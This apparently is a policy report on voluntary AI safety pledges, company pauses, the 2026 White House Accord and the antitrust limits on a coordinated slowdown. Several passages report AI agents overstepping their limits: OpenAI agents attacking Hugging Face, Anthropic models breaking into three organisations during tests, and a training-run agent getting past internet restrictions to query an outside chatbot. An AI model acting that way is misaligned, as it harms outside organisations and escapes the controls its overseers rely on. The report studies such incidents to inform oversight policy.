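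Developers could strengthen that shared interest by insuring each other, as nuclear operators do. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, favours a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual one, that would insure a few leading developers against catastrophes. He doubts that it would form unless the government required developers to buy such insurance.

Developers most lack outside enforcement. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King concludes that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and on a clear and impartial check of who complies. Embedded evaluators could provide that check. So far, no AI regulator can shut down a training run the way the NRC can shut down a reactor. None of the six agreements gave outsiders a right to enforce it, unlike the Bangladesh Accord,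 a factory-safety contract that clothing brands signed with trade unions.

The nuclear operators had all four features and improved a great deal, but they never had to slow down. The biologists slowed down for seven months, with little money at stake. No company in the six cases gave up a large profit for years to protect people outside the agreement.

### The cases nobody writes about

These six cases are a poor sample because they are famous. INPO has a book about it because it seemed to work. The German cartel became known because Daimler confessed, and similar cartels that nobody reported may have lasted longer and done more damage. Few historians study agreements that achieved a little or faded away. Suppose that of 100 agreements, 10 succeed brilliantly, 10 fail badly and 80 make hardly any difference. If only the first 20 become famous, someone who knows only those will think that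 half of all agreements succeed, when 10% do.

Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations, finds environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government already distrust or consider dangerous. These industries often face new laws and angry neighbours at the same time, so they might have improved without a code, as the chemical companies outside Responsible Care did.

The comparisons of chemical plants are therefore better evidence than the other five histories, because they show what similar companies did without the agreement. AI has no such comparison group. If all the leading developers sign, as the nuclear operators did, researchers will find it very hard to tell whether the agreement made anyone safer.

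## What have AI developers agreed so far, and have they kept to it?

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, protect them from theft and report on their risks. Eight more companies made the same promises in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises did not limit how fast anyone could develop AI, and neither the government nor the companies set up a way to check whether the signatories kept them.

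### What the first pledge achieved

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately, agreed on about 76% of the scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

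The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. xAI had not signed.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief would need them to run it. Companies also did poorly (34%) on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. But all 16 companies published what their models could do, which, as Wang and colleagues note, companies have a market incentive to do anyway.

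These scores measure disclosure, and a company may have done more than it published. This is most likely for security, since a detailed description of a company's defences could help thieves. But some scores were generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, in many cases because they made no models that produce either.

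It is also unclear how much the pledge changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that followed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. As with Responsible Care, a signatory can point to good conduct it would have shown without signing.

The July wording covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so the commitments didn't apply to a company's new model if it only matched the leading ones. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

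### Thresholds that each company sets for itself

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting thresholds above which it would consider risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No other joint pledge has come as close to limiting development. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has reached them.

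Three of the leading developers had published frameworks before the Seoul summit: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google a few days beforehand. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, just before the deadline. Some signatories, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, missed it.

xAI published only a draft in February 2025. The draft applied to future models that the company had not yet begun to develop, and xAI said it would finish a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out in May that the date had passed. xAI published a full framework in August, and the delay had no formal consequences.

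The best-known accusation concerns Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it about three weeks later. In August, about 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises on transparency. Google replied that it was keeping them, and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Both sides could defend their position because the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a new model.

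Companies that signed the Seoul commitments also agreed to explain how, "if at all", they involve governments, researchers and the public in assessing risks, so a company that involves none of them can comply by saying so.

### Promises that lapse when a rival moves ahead

A company's own policy can be stricter than a joint pledge, but the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer hold back development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set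 the pace, and the world could be less safe.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a different escape clause. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". The company reasons that a rival's unsafe release raises the danger for everyone, so OpenAI's own precautions then prevent less of it.

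A conditional promise can be sensible. In the yearly example, A does better by racing if B races, so A would struggle to keep an unconditional promise of restraint, and B would have little reason to believe it. The condition may also deter B from racing, because B gains less if A responds.

Anthropic's promise binds it only while it is well ahead of its rivals, so a rival that catches up can release Anthropic from the promise, however careful that rival is. If every developer had the same clause, it would bind at most one of them at any time, because only one can be well ahead of all the others. It would bind none of them in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

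OpenAI's condition depends on a rival's conduct, which makes it closer to the retaliation that can sustain an agreement. But it could still let standards fall a long way. Suppose three developers have safeguards that rate 10, 8 and 3 on some scale. The first two could each drop to 4 and truthfully claim to be more protective than the third, so a company that never signed anything could set the standard for the whole industry.

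The requirement that overall risk not rise meaningfully should limit this, but each company applies it only to its own decision. If five developers relax their safeguards and each adds a 2% risk of catastrophe, together they add almost 10%, even though each can call its own contribution small.

These clauses would be less likely to break down if an outsider had to confirm that a rival had cut its safeguards before a developer could cut its own, and if the developer had to restore them once the rival did the same. Without an independent check, a developer under commercial pressure has an incentive to assume that its competitors have cut their safeguards.

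### Pauses and calls for a slower pace

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes it as a reversal, because he had revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day back in office. The review did not cover the speed of training.

The pressure to slow down came from inside the companies. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July could not commit their employers to anything, but they have some power that the public lacks, because they can resign and describe what they saw. Two researchers did so in September. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave a similar warning.

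OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in August. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to its post *Path to Astra*. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

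OpenAI paused work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past the company's internet restrictions on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. According to The Wall Street Journal, it also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

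These pauses slowed some work, which none of the joint pledges required companies to do. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again, and outsiders had to rely on its account of both.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. It could not take the other two alone, and only those would limit the pace of progress.

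Other leaders voiced support, but their replies differed in substance. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk also backed Amodei but doubted that research would slow. Hassabis supported the call, but The National reports that he had stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, so he no longer controlled Google's pace when he replied.

ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg, who was less enthusiastic, pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns and implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, called the predictions of disaster "irresponsible", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if the other companies all slowed down.

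Developers have made the most progress on the first step. Anthropic and OpenAI have both brought in embedded evaluators, although Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI has fully kept Altman's promise. The joint agreements developers signed after Amodei's essay did not include the second step, a common pace.

### Has the standards body been launched?

In July, Hassabis proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the three companies hoped to launch the organisation by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

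The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is best regarded as planned, although some accounts treat it as if it already existed. It therefore has no record of compliance to assess. The detailed reporting describes a plan with a tentative name and no chief executive, and relies on unnamed people familiar with the discussions. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that The Next Web had not independently confirmed the report.

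According to the reports Stan summarises, the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The reports do not mention any limit on the speed of development or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private body, but a federal agency oversees it, and most brokers who deal with the public must belong to it. It can fine or expel brokers. Stan reports that the AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Without government backing, the new body would resemble Responsible Care more than FINRA, because a company that disliked its rules could leave.

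Smaller developers may have little say in those rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who would write them. The public could raise the same objection, since none of the reported plans gives it a role in writing them.

### The White House Accord

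The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, fits on one page. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that prevent them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

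Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Accord states that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time, but it includes no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

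The auditors are the Accord's main improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had nobody to check them. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, so each company can choose the firm that will judge it. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what those controls are meant to do. Certification under Responsible Care had a similar weakness.

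The signatories agreed on their first deadlines at a meeting with government officials on 3 December, about nine weeks after signing. Reuters reported that they would form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December 2026. They would have "minimum internal standards" in place by 31 January 2027 and would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

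In early December, it was too soon to say whether the companies had kept the Accord. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators, who might satisfy part of it. Once the deadlines pass, it will be easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but much harder to learn what the auditor found, because the Accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

The public's only representative in the Accord is the government. Trump signed it, but he had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" earlier that month. In October he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the force will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, among others, and report within 120 days, by early February 2027. Outsiders can therefore comment on government policy,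 but they have no role in checking or changing the Accord.

### Would audits slow the race?

Gan applies his model of three racing developers to the Accord and concludes that it would not slow them. The audits concern safety, and each developer still chooses how much computing power to put into capability research. It would gain as much as before by getting ahead of its rivals, so it would race just as hard.

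The audits could still reduce the danger by making developers do more safety work. To find out how much this might help, Gan raises the share of computing power that every developer spends on safety from 5% to 10% and then to 25%.

| Computing power spent on safety | Share that racing developers put into capability research | Risk of catastrophe if they race | Risk under a common rule on research |
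|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4% |

In the model, using five times as much computing power for safety lowers the risk by about 21 percentage points, while a common rule on research lowers it by 69 points with no extra safety work. Developers respond to greater safety by racing faster, because extra speed has become less dangerous for them. The same happens if audits make safety research more productive. A 25% increase in productivity would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

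Gan's result overstates the Accord's benefits in one respect, because the Accord doesn't require companies to spend anything extra on safety. But it may also understate them. At a 25% safety share, racing developers in Gan's model put all their remaining computing power into research and leave none for customers. Real companies need revenue from customers, so they probably couldn't speed up as much.

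Gan acknowledges that the model also does not measure how well the audits would work. An auditor who found that an AI system was trying to escape its developer's control might persuade the board to stop training it. The Accord could then prevent a disaster without slowing the race in general.

Gan adds that a voluntary pledge on speed would fail too, because each developer would gain by breaking it. This follows from a model in which developers choose their research share only once, so nobody can retaliate. In the models where developers choose repeatedly, they can keep such a pledge if they are patient and can detect a breach quickly. The Accord's auditors could help detect breaches, but only if the companies also agreed on a speed and asked the auditors to check it.

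### Broader pledges with fewer of the leaders

In November, developers signed a more international pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security. Ten companies support it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, as do the governments of Canada, France, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain. According to BetaKit, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers, follow common technical standards and shut down systems that go wrong.

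The promise to shut systems down has no counterpart in the Accord's four layers. It could protect outsiders from an incident already under way, but it doesn't limit how fast a company trains its next model. BetaKit reports that it is unclear how the signatories will enforce their commitments. The six governments can speak for their own citizens, but most leading developers are in the United States, which did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. If a shared standard slows testing or release, OpenAI and Anthropic will have to follow it, while their rivals Google and Meta will not.

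The latest pledge, the Dumfries House Principles for AI, is looser still. King Charles III presented it at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attending. The principles call on developers to share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". That would matter a great deal to non-parties if it obliged companies to pay for those harms, but The National reports that the principles aren't meant to shape future regulation.

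The table compares the main steps so far.

| Step | Does it limit speed? | Who checks? | What does a breach cost? | Do non-parties have a voice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | Nobody officially | Reputation | Only through the government |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Only above a company's own risk thresholds | Mostly the company | Reputation | Only if the company consults them |
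| Staff letter, July 2026 | No, it binds nobody | Nobody | Nothing | No |
| Companies' own pauses, 2026 | Yes, mostly for a few weeks | The company | Reputation | No |
| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | The second and third would | Embedded evaluators | Reputation | Only indirectly |
| Standards Authority, planned | Not in the reported plans | The authority and certified auditors | Not yet known | None reported |
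| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | Auditors whom the companies choose | Reputation | Only through the government |
| Paris call, November 2026 | No | Some independent testers | Unclear | Through six governments |

Developers have become more willing to let outsiders look at their work. They have not jointly agreed to limit how fast they develop AI, and none of the steps they have taken includes a fixed penalty for breaking a promise.

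### What do the pauses reveal about motives?

The companies' pauses are better evidence than their pledges, because a company gives something up when it stops work. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice within two months, without any agreement that its rivals would do the same. These pauses show at least that competition does not rule out every pause.

But a developer that cared only about its profits might have made the same decisions. The August pauses followed incidents in which the companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems. Such incidents expose a company to lawsuits and new regulation. A model that goes beyond its limits is also hard to sell, because few businesses would want to give it access to their computers. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

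Anthropic's six-week delay in November looks more like a deliberate choice to go slower, but it fits the company's policy of holding back mainly when it has a lead, and Karpf thought it had one. A leader can wait six weeks and perhaps still be ahead, but a company in third place may permanently lose customers by waiting that long.

Short pauses may also cost developers little. In Gan's scenario, a racing developer that waits one more month loses 2.75% of its expected earnings. But the delay also makes a catastrophe less likely, which is worth about as much to the developer, since it would otherwise have chosen a different speed. A purely selfish developer could therefore wait six weeks and be almost no worse off, though the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 74%.

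A longer pause would be more informative, because these two effects stop cancelling out once a developer moves far from the speed that suits it best. A developer would give the strongest evidence of concern for non-parties if it gave up several months of progress, while its rivals kept going, to prevent harm almost entirely to other people. None of the pauses in 2026 clearly meets that description.

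Rivals also watch the pauses. In the assurance game, if B gives up something to pause, A might trust B enough to restrain itself too. A has much less reason to change its mind if B would have paused anyway for its own benefit.

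## Does competition law allow developers to agree to slow down?

When Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, it announced the decision as its own, so it ran little risk under competition law. If Anthropic and OpenAI had promised each other to delay, they could have faced lawsuits, heavy damages and possibly criminal charges, even if their reasons were good.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements between separate businesses to restrain trade. Almost any business contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal per se (in themselves). Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement existed, the defendants can't justify it by its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the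 "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that an agreement to limit output normally falls under the per se rule. Oil producers that agree to pump less can charge more for each barrel. AI developers that agree to train more slowly or release later would likewise give customers less than competition would have. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save such an agreement once a court has classed it as a "naked" restraint, one whose only purpose is to limit competition.

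Developers could try to avoid that label. According to Felstead, courts sometimes use the rule of reason when they have little experience with a type of agreement, or when a product could not exist unless competitors agreed on something, as sports teams must agree on the rules of a game. The first argument is more promising for AI developers, since a joint pause on AI would be new to the courts. The second is weaker because developers already sell their models without agreeing on how fast to develop them.

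### The engineers who said competition was dangerous

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an argument much like the one AI developers make when they say that competition forces them to neglect safety. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them, so clients could not compare prices. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would push engineers to bid low and then do inferior work, endangering the people who used their buildings and bridges.

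The Court refused to consider whether low bids made buildings dangerous. Congress had decided in favour of competition when it passed the Sherman Act, and the Court held that this policy "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". An industry that thinks competition endangers the public has to ask Congress for an exception. The Court did leave room for a narrower rule aimed at deceptively low bids.

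The decision also limits what developers could argue under the rule of reason. If an agreement makes AI models more reliable, customers get a better product, and a court can count that as a benefit to competition. But a court may be unable to count the benefit to a nurse whose hospital never bought the model but who becomes less likely to suffer from an attack. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the 1978 decision arguably rules out offsetting lost competition with benefits of this kind. Courts could then disregard the same external costs as the developers do.

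### Which forms of cooperation are risky?

The ratings in this table are rough, because a court would look at the details of each arrangement.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Low | Nobody agrees to sell less |
| Running common tests | Low | Each developer still decides what to release |
| Setting joint standards | Low to moderate | Standards can shut out smaller rivals |
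| Pausing alone, with no promise to anyone | Very low | There is no agreement |
| Pausing individually under a shared rule | High | One developer's failed test stops another's work |
| An explicit joint pause | Very high | Competitors agree to limit output |

Developers can share safety findings with fairly little antitrust risk if they stick to technical matters. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this policy as a useful model for reporting flaws and misuse of AI, but notes that the policy doesn't settle whether developers may coordinate their pace or release dates.

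The legal risk rises if developers tell each other how much they are investing in training or when they plan to release a model, since competitors can use this information to avoid competing. The same information would show whether a developer was keeping a pacing agreement, which is another reason to let an embedded evaluator check it instead of other developers.

Developers already use common tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models, but only on those already publicly available. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that this may have been partly because they feared regulators. Joint standards need more care, because an industry can write them to suit its largest members. Another expert in the Chamber's survey points to a "long history" of anticompetitive standards that industries presented as safety measures.

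### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme for a joint pause. Under this scheme, developers have their models tested for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research. The other developers are told and do the same with their own similar models. They then investigate the danger, add safeguards, and resume work only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

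The scheme comes in four versions, and Felstead finds that the legal risk varies greatly between them.

In the first, developers promise nothing and pause only because the public expects it. This carries little legal risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements, and courts have held that competitors don't make one merely by watching and copying each other.

In the second, developers sign a contract with one another to pause. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat this as an illegal limit on output.

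The third replaces that contract with separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor. Each developer promises to pause if the auditor reports that any developer's model has failed. Felstead thinks this could still work like a joint limit on output, although an independent auditor and objective tests would help developers argue that the rule of reason should apply.

In the fourth, the law requires the pause, and developers that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

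Courts disagree about how far using a go-between protects competitors from antitrust liability. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), a federal appeals court in July revived a lawsuit accusing Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing room rates through shared pricing software. The hotels allegedly knew that their competitors were giving the software private data. In 2025 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. The Ninth Circuit also covers California, where most leading AI developers are based.

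The legally safest version of a slowdown gives developers the least reason to trust each other. In the earlier assurance game, A should restrain itself only if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to do the same. A private conversation could give A that confidence, but a plaintiff could later use that conversation as evidence of an agreement.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in federal court in California. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. They want triple damages, a jury trial and a court order against the alleged agreement.

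Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs hope to represent every individual in the United States who has bought a paid subscription to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini since 12 September. They want an order forbidding joint limits on the speed of development, computing power, training and release dates, while leaving each company free to take its own safety measures.

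The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself for safety or, according to AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Nor do they claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. But in the complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they deny that competitors may "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the Court's reasoning about the engineers.

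The complaint relies only on public evidence and, Stan reports, contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs argue this shows that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

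The companies can reasonably reply that, although their leaders publicly favoured a slower pace, none of the reported statements set a speed, a date or a limit on computing power. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. If the case reaches the stage where the companies must hand over internal messages, those may show whether they made such an agreement in private.

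The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something. In a separate case described by Legal 500, consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. AI subscribers could have the same difficulty proving which better models they missed, although their loss would be easier to prove if developers had jointly delayed a finished model.

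The court disputes reported so far have been about procedure. Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself. That ruling does not decide whether the companies made an agreement or broke the law.

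### The request for a waiver

Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October the request had apparently grown. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Not all developers thought they needed one, since Lehane had said in September that the three companies could discuss safety without a waiver.

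The Trump administration's response was mostly hostile. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, according to Mondaq, that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that leading companies could use both to keep new competitors out. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he called his suspicion a personal opinion and left AI policy to the president.

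Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered a meeting to any leading developer with a concern. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, two enforcers from the Biden administration, also saw no need for an exemption. Officials from both parties were therefore sceptical of an exemption but willing to accept some cooperation on safety.

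Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. According to the complaint filed a day later, Congress had not enacted one. Senator Josh Hawley has said that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies have an exemption.

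### Approval without an exemption

A developer that wants some legal certainty can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department can say that it doesn't currently intend to sue. This suits a specific plan, such as a common test for whether models can hack other systems. But a letter doesn't prevent private lawsuits like the subscribers' case, and a later administration could have different priorities.

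General guidance would have similar limits. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, so he may be open to issuing new guidelines. The old ones included "safety zones", such as one for competitors with a combined market share of 20% or less. The leading AI developers' combined share would probably be too large to qualify.

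The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers firmer protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, and it lets companies that notify the government limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. Joint safety testing would probably qualify. But the law excludes agreements that restrict what the parties supply or market, so it doesn't clearly protect a pause.

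Felstead proposes that Congress extend the act to pauses that developers can show are linked to reducing risk. Each pause would need a specific trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that exempts sharing information about cyber threats. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would create a similar exemption for "frontier model risk", but it covers exchanging information and assistance, so it might not cover a promise to stop training.

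### The European Union

European law also makes a joint slowdown risky. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and lists agreements to limit "technical development" as an example. But it allows an exception if an agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefits, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place.

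Under EU law, developers can in principle defend any agreement by its benefits, even one that American courts would treat as illegal per se. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on sustainability agreements count some benefits to society as a whole, provided the affected consumers share in them enough to make up for the harm they suffer. Developers could try a similar argument, since chatbot subscribers would also be safer if a catastrophe became less likely. That argument would be harder to make for benefits to people in other countries or later generations. The Commission also has reason to be suspicious of such agreements, because it recently fined carmakers for agreeing not to compete on cleaner diesel exhaust.

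### Does the law protect the public or endanger it?

Felstead argues that a coordinated pause could be the most practical and useful safety measure available, and that fear of a lawsuit may prevent it even if developers would win in court. The two-developer example suggests that a small perceived risk would be enough to prevent it. Mutual restraint raises each developer's expected profit by only 4.1, so if each sees a 10% chance of paying damages above 41, the agreement is no longer worth signing, although it would spare non-parties an expected loss of 1,800.

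Critics think the law protects the public from companies that would profit from less competition. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objects to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules behind a waiver. Kanter argues that companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe.

Kanter's point is strongest for dangers to customers, since a company can win business with a safer product. It is weaker for dangers to non-parties, because a developer that holds back alone loses business to its competitor, as in the two-developer example. One expert in the Chamber's survey draws a similar conclusion, opposing an exemption but favouring regulation because developers have shown they lack the incentive to prevent the danger themselves.

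The critics are right that a safety agreement can also work as a cartel, and the extra profits that should worry an antitrust regulator make the agreement easier to keep. Suppose slower competition saves the two developers so much on computing and staff that each earns 55 under mutual restraint, instead of 45, if no catastrophe happens. Each would then expect 53.9 a year from keeping the agreement. If a breach still brings in 66 and a race still yields 40, the discount factor needed to sustain the agreement falls from 0.84 to 0.47.

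Non-parties might still gain from such an agreement, because the chance of a catastrophe would fall just as much. But the developers could then want to slow down even when there was no danger, and customers would face higher prices or worse products as a result.

The two sides also disagree about who should decide. The Court told the engineers to take their case to Congress, which can consider the interests of people who are neither developers nor customers. That is a good reason not to let companies exempt themselves. But if Congress does nothing, competition continues whether or not it is safe. The subscribers can sue over slower progress, but people who fear a catastrophe have no antitrust claim against companies that race independently.

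### How to tell a safety agreement from a cartel

Regulators could use several tests to decide which agreements deserve protection.

| Question | Points to safety | Points to a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a slowdown? | A measured danger | A date or market share the parties chose |
| When does it end? | When safeguards pass an independent test | When the parties decide |
| How does it treat new companies? | Duties depend on how dangerous their models are | It binds or excludes them whatever the danger |
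| What happens to prices? | The parties keep competing on price | They set prices or share pricing plans |
| May a member be more careful? | Yes | Only with the others' consent |
| Would members want it if there were no danger? | Probably not | Yes |

The first two questions are about whether the terms depend on the risk. For example, developers could agree to pause any model that breaks out of a secure test environment and to resume once an outside evaluator has confirmed a fix. A promise to release no more than one model a year would be more suspicious, because it would apply equally to safe and dangerous models. But measurements of AI risk are still uncertain, and developers could choose a test that gives the result they want, so someone else should select the test.

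Uniform rules can also hurt new companies. If certification costs $20 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue spends half. Exempting every small company would be risky, since one of them might build a dangerous model. It would be better to base the duties on what a model can do and charge smaller companies less for certification.

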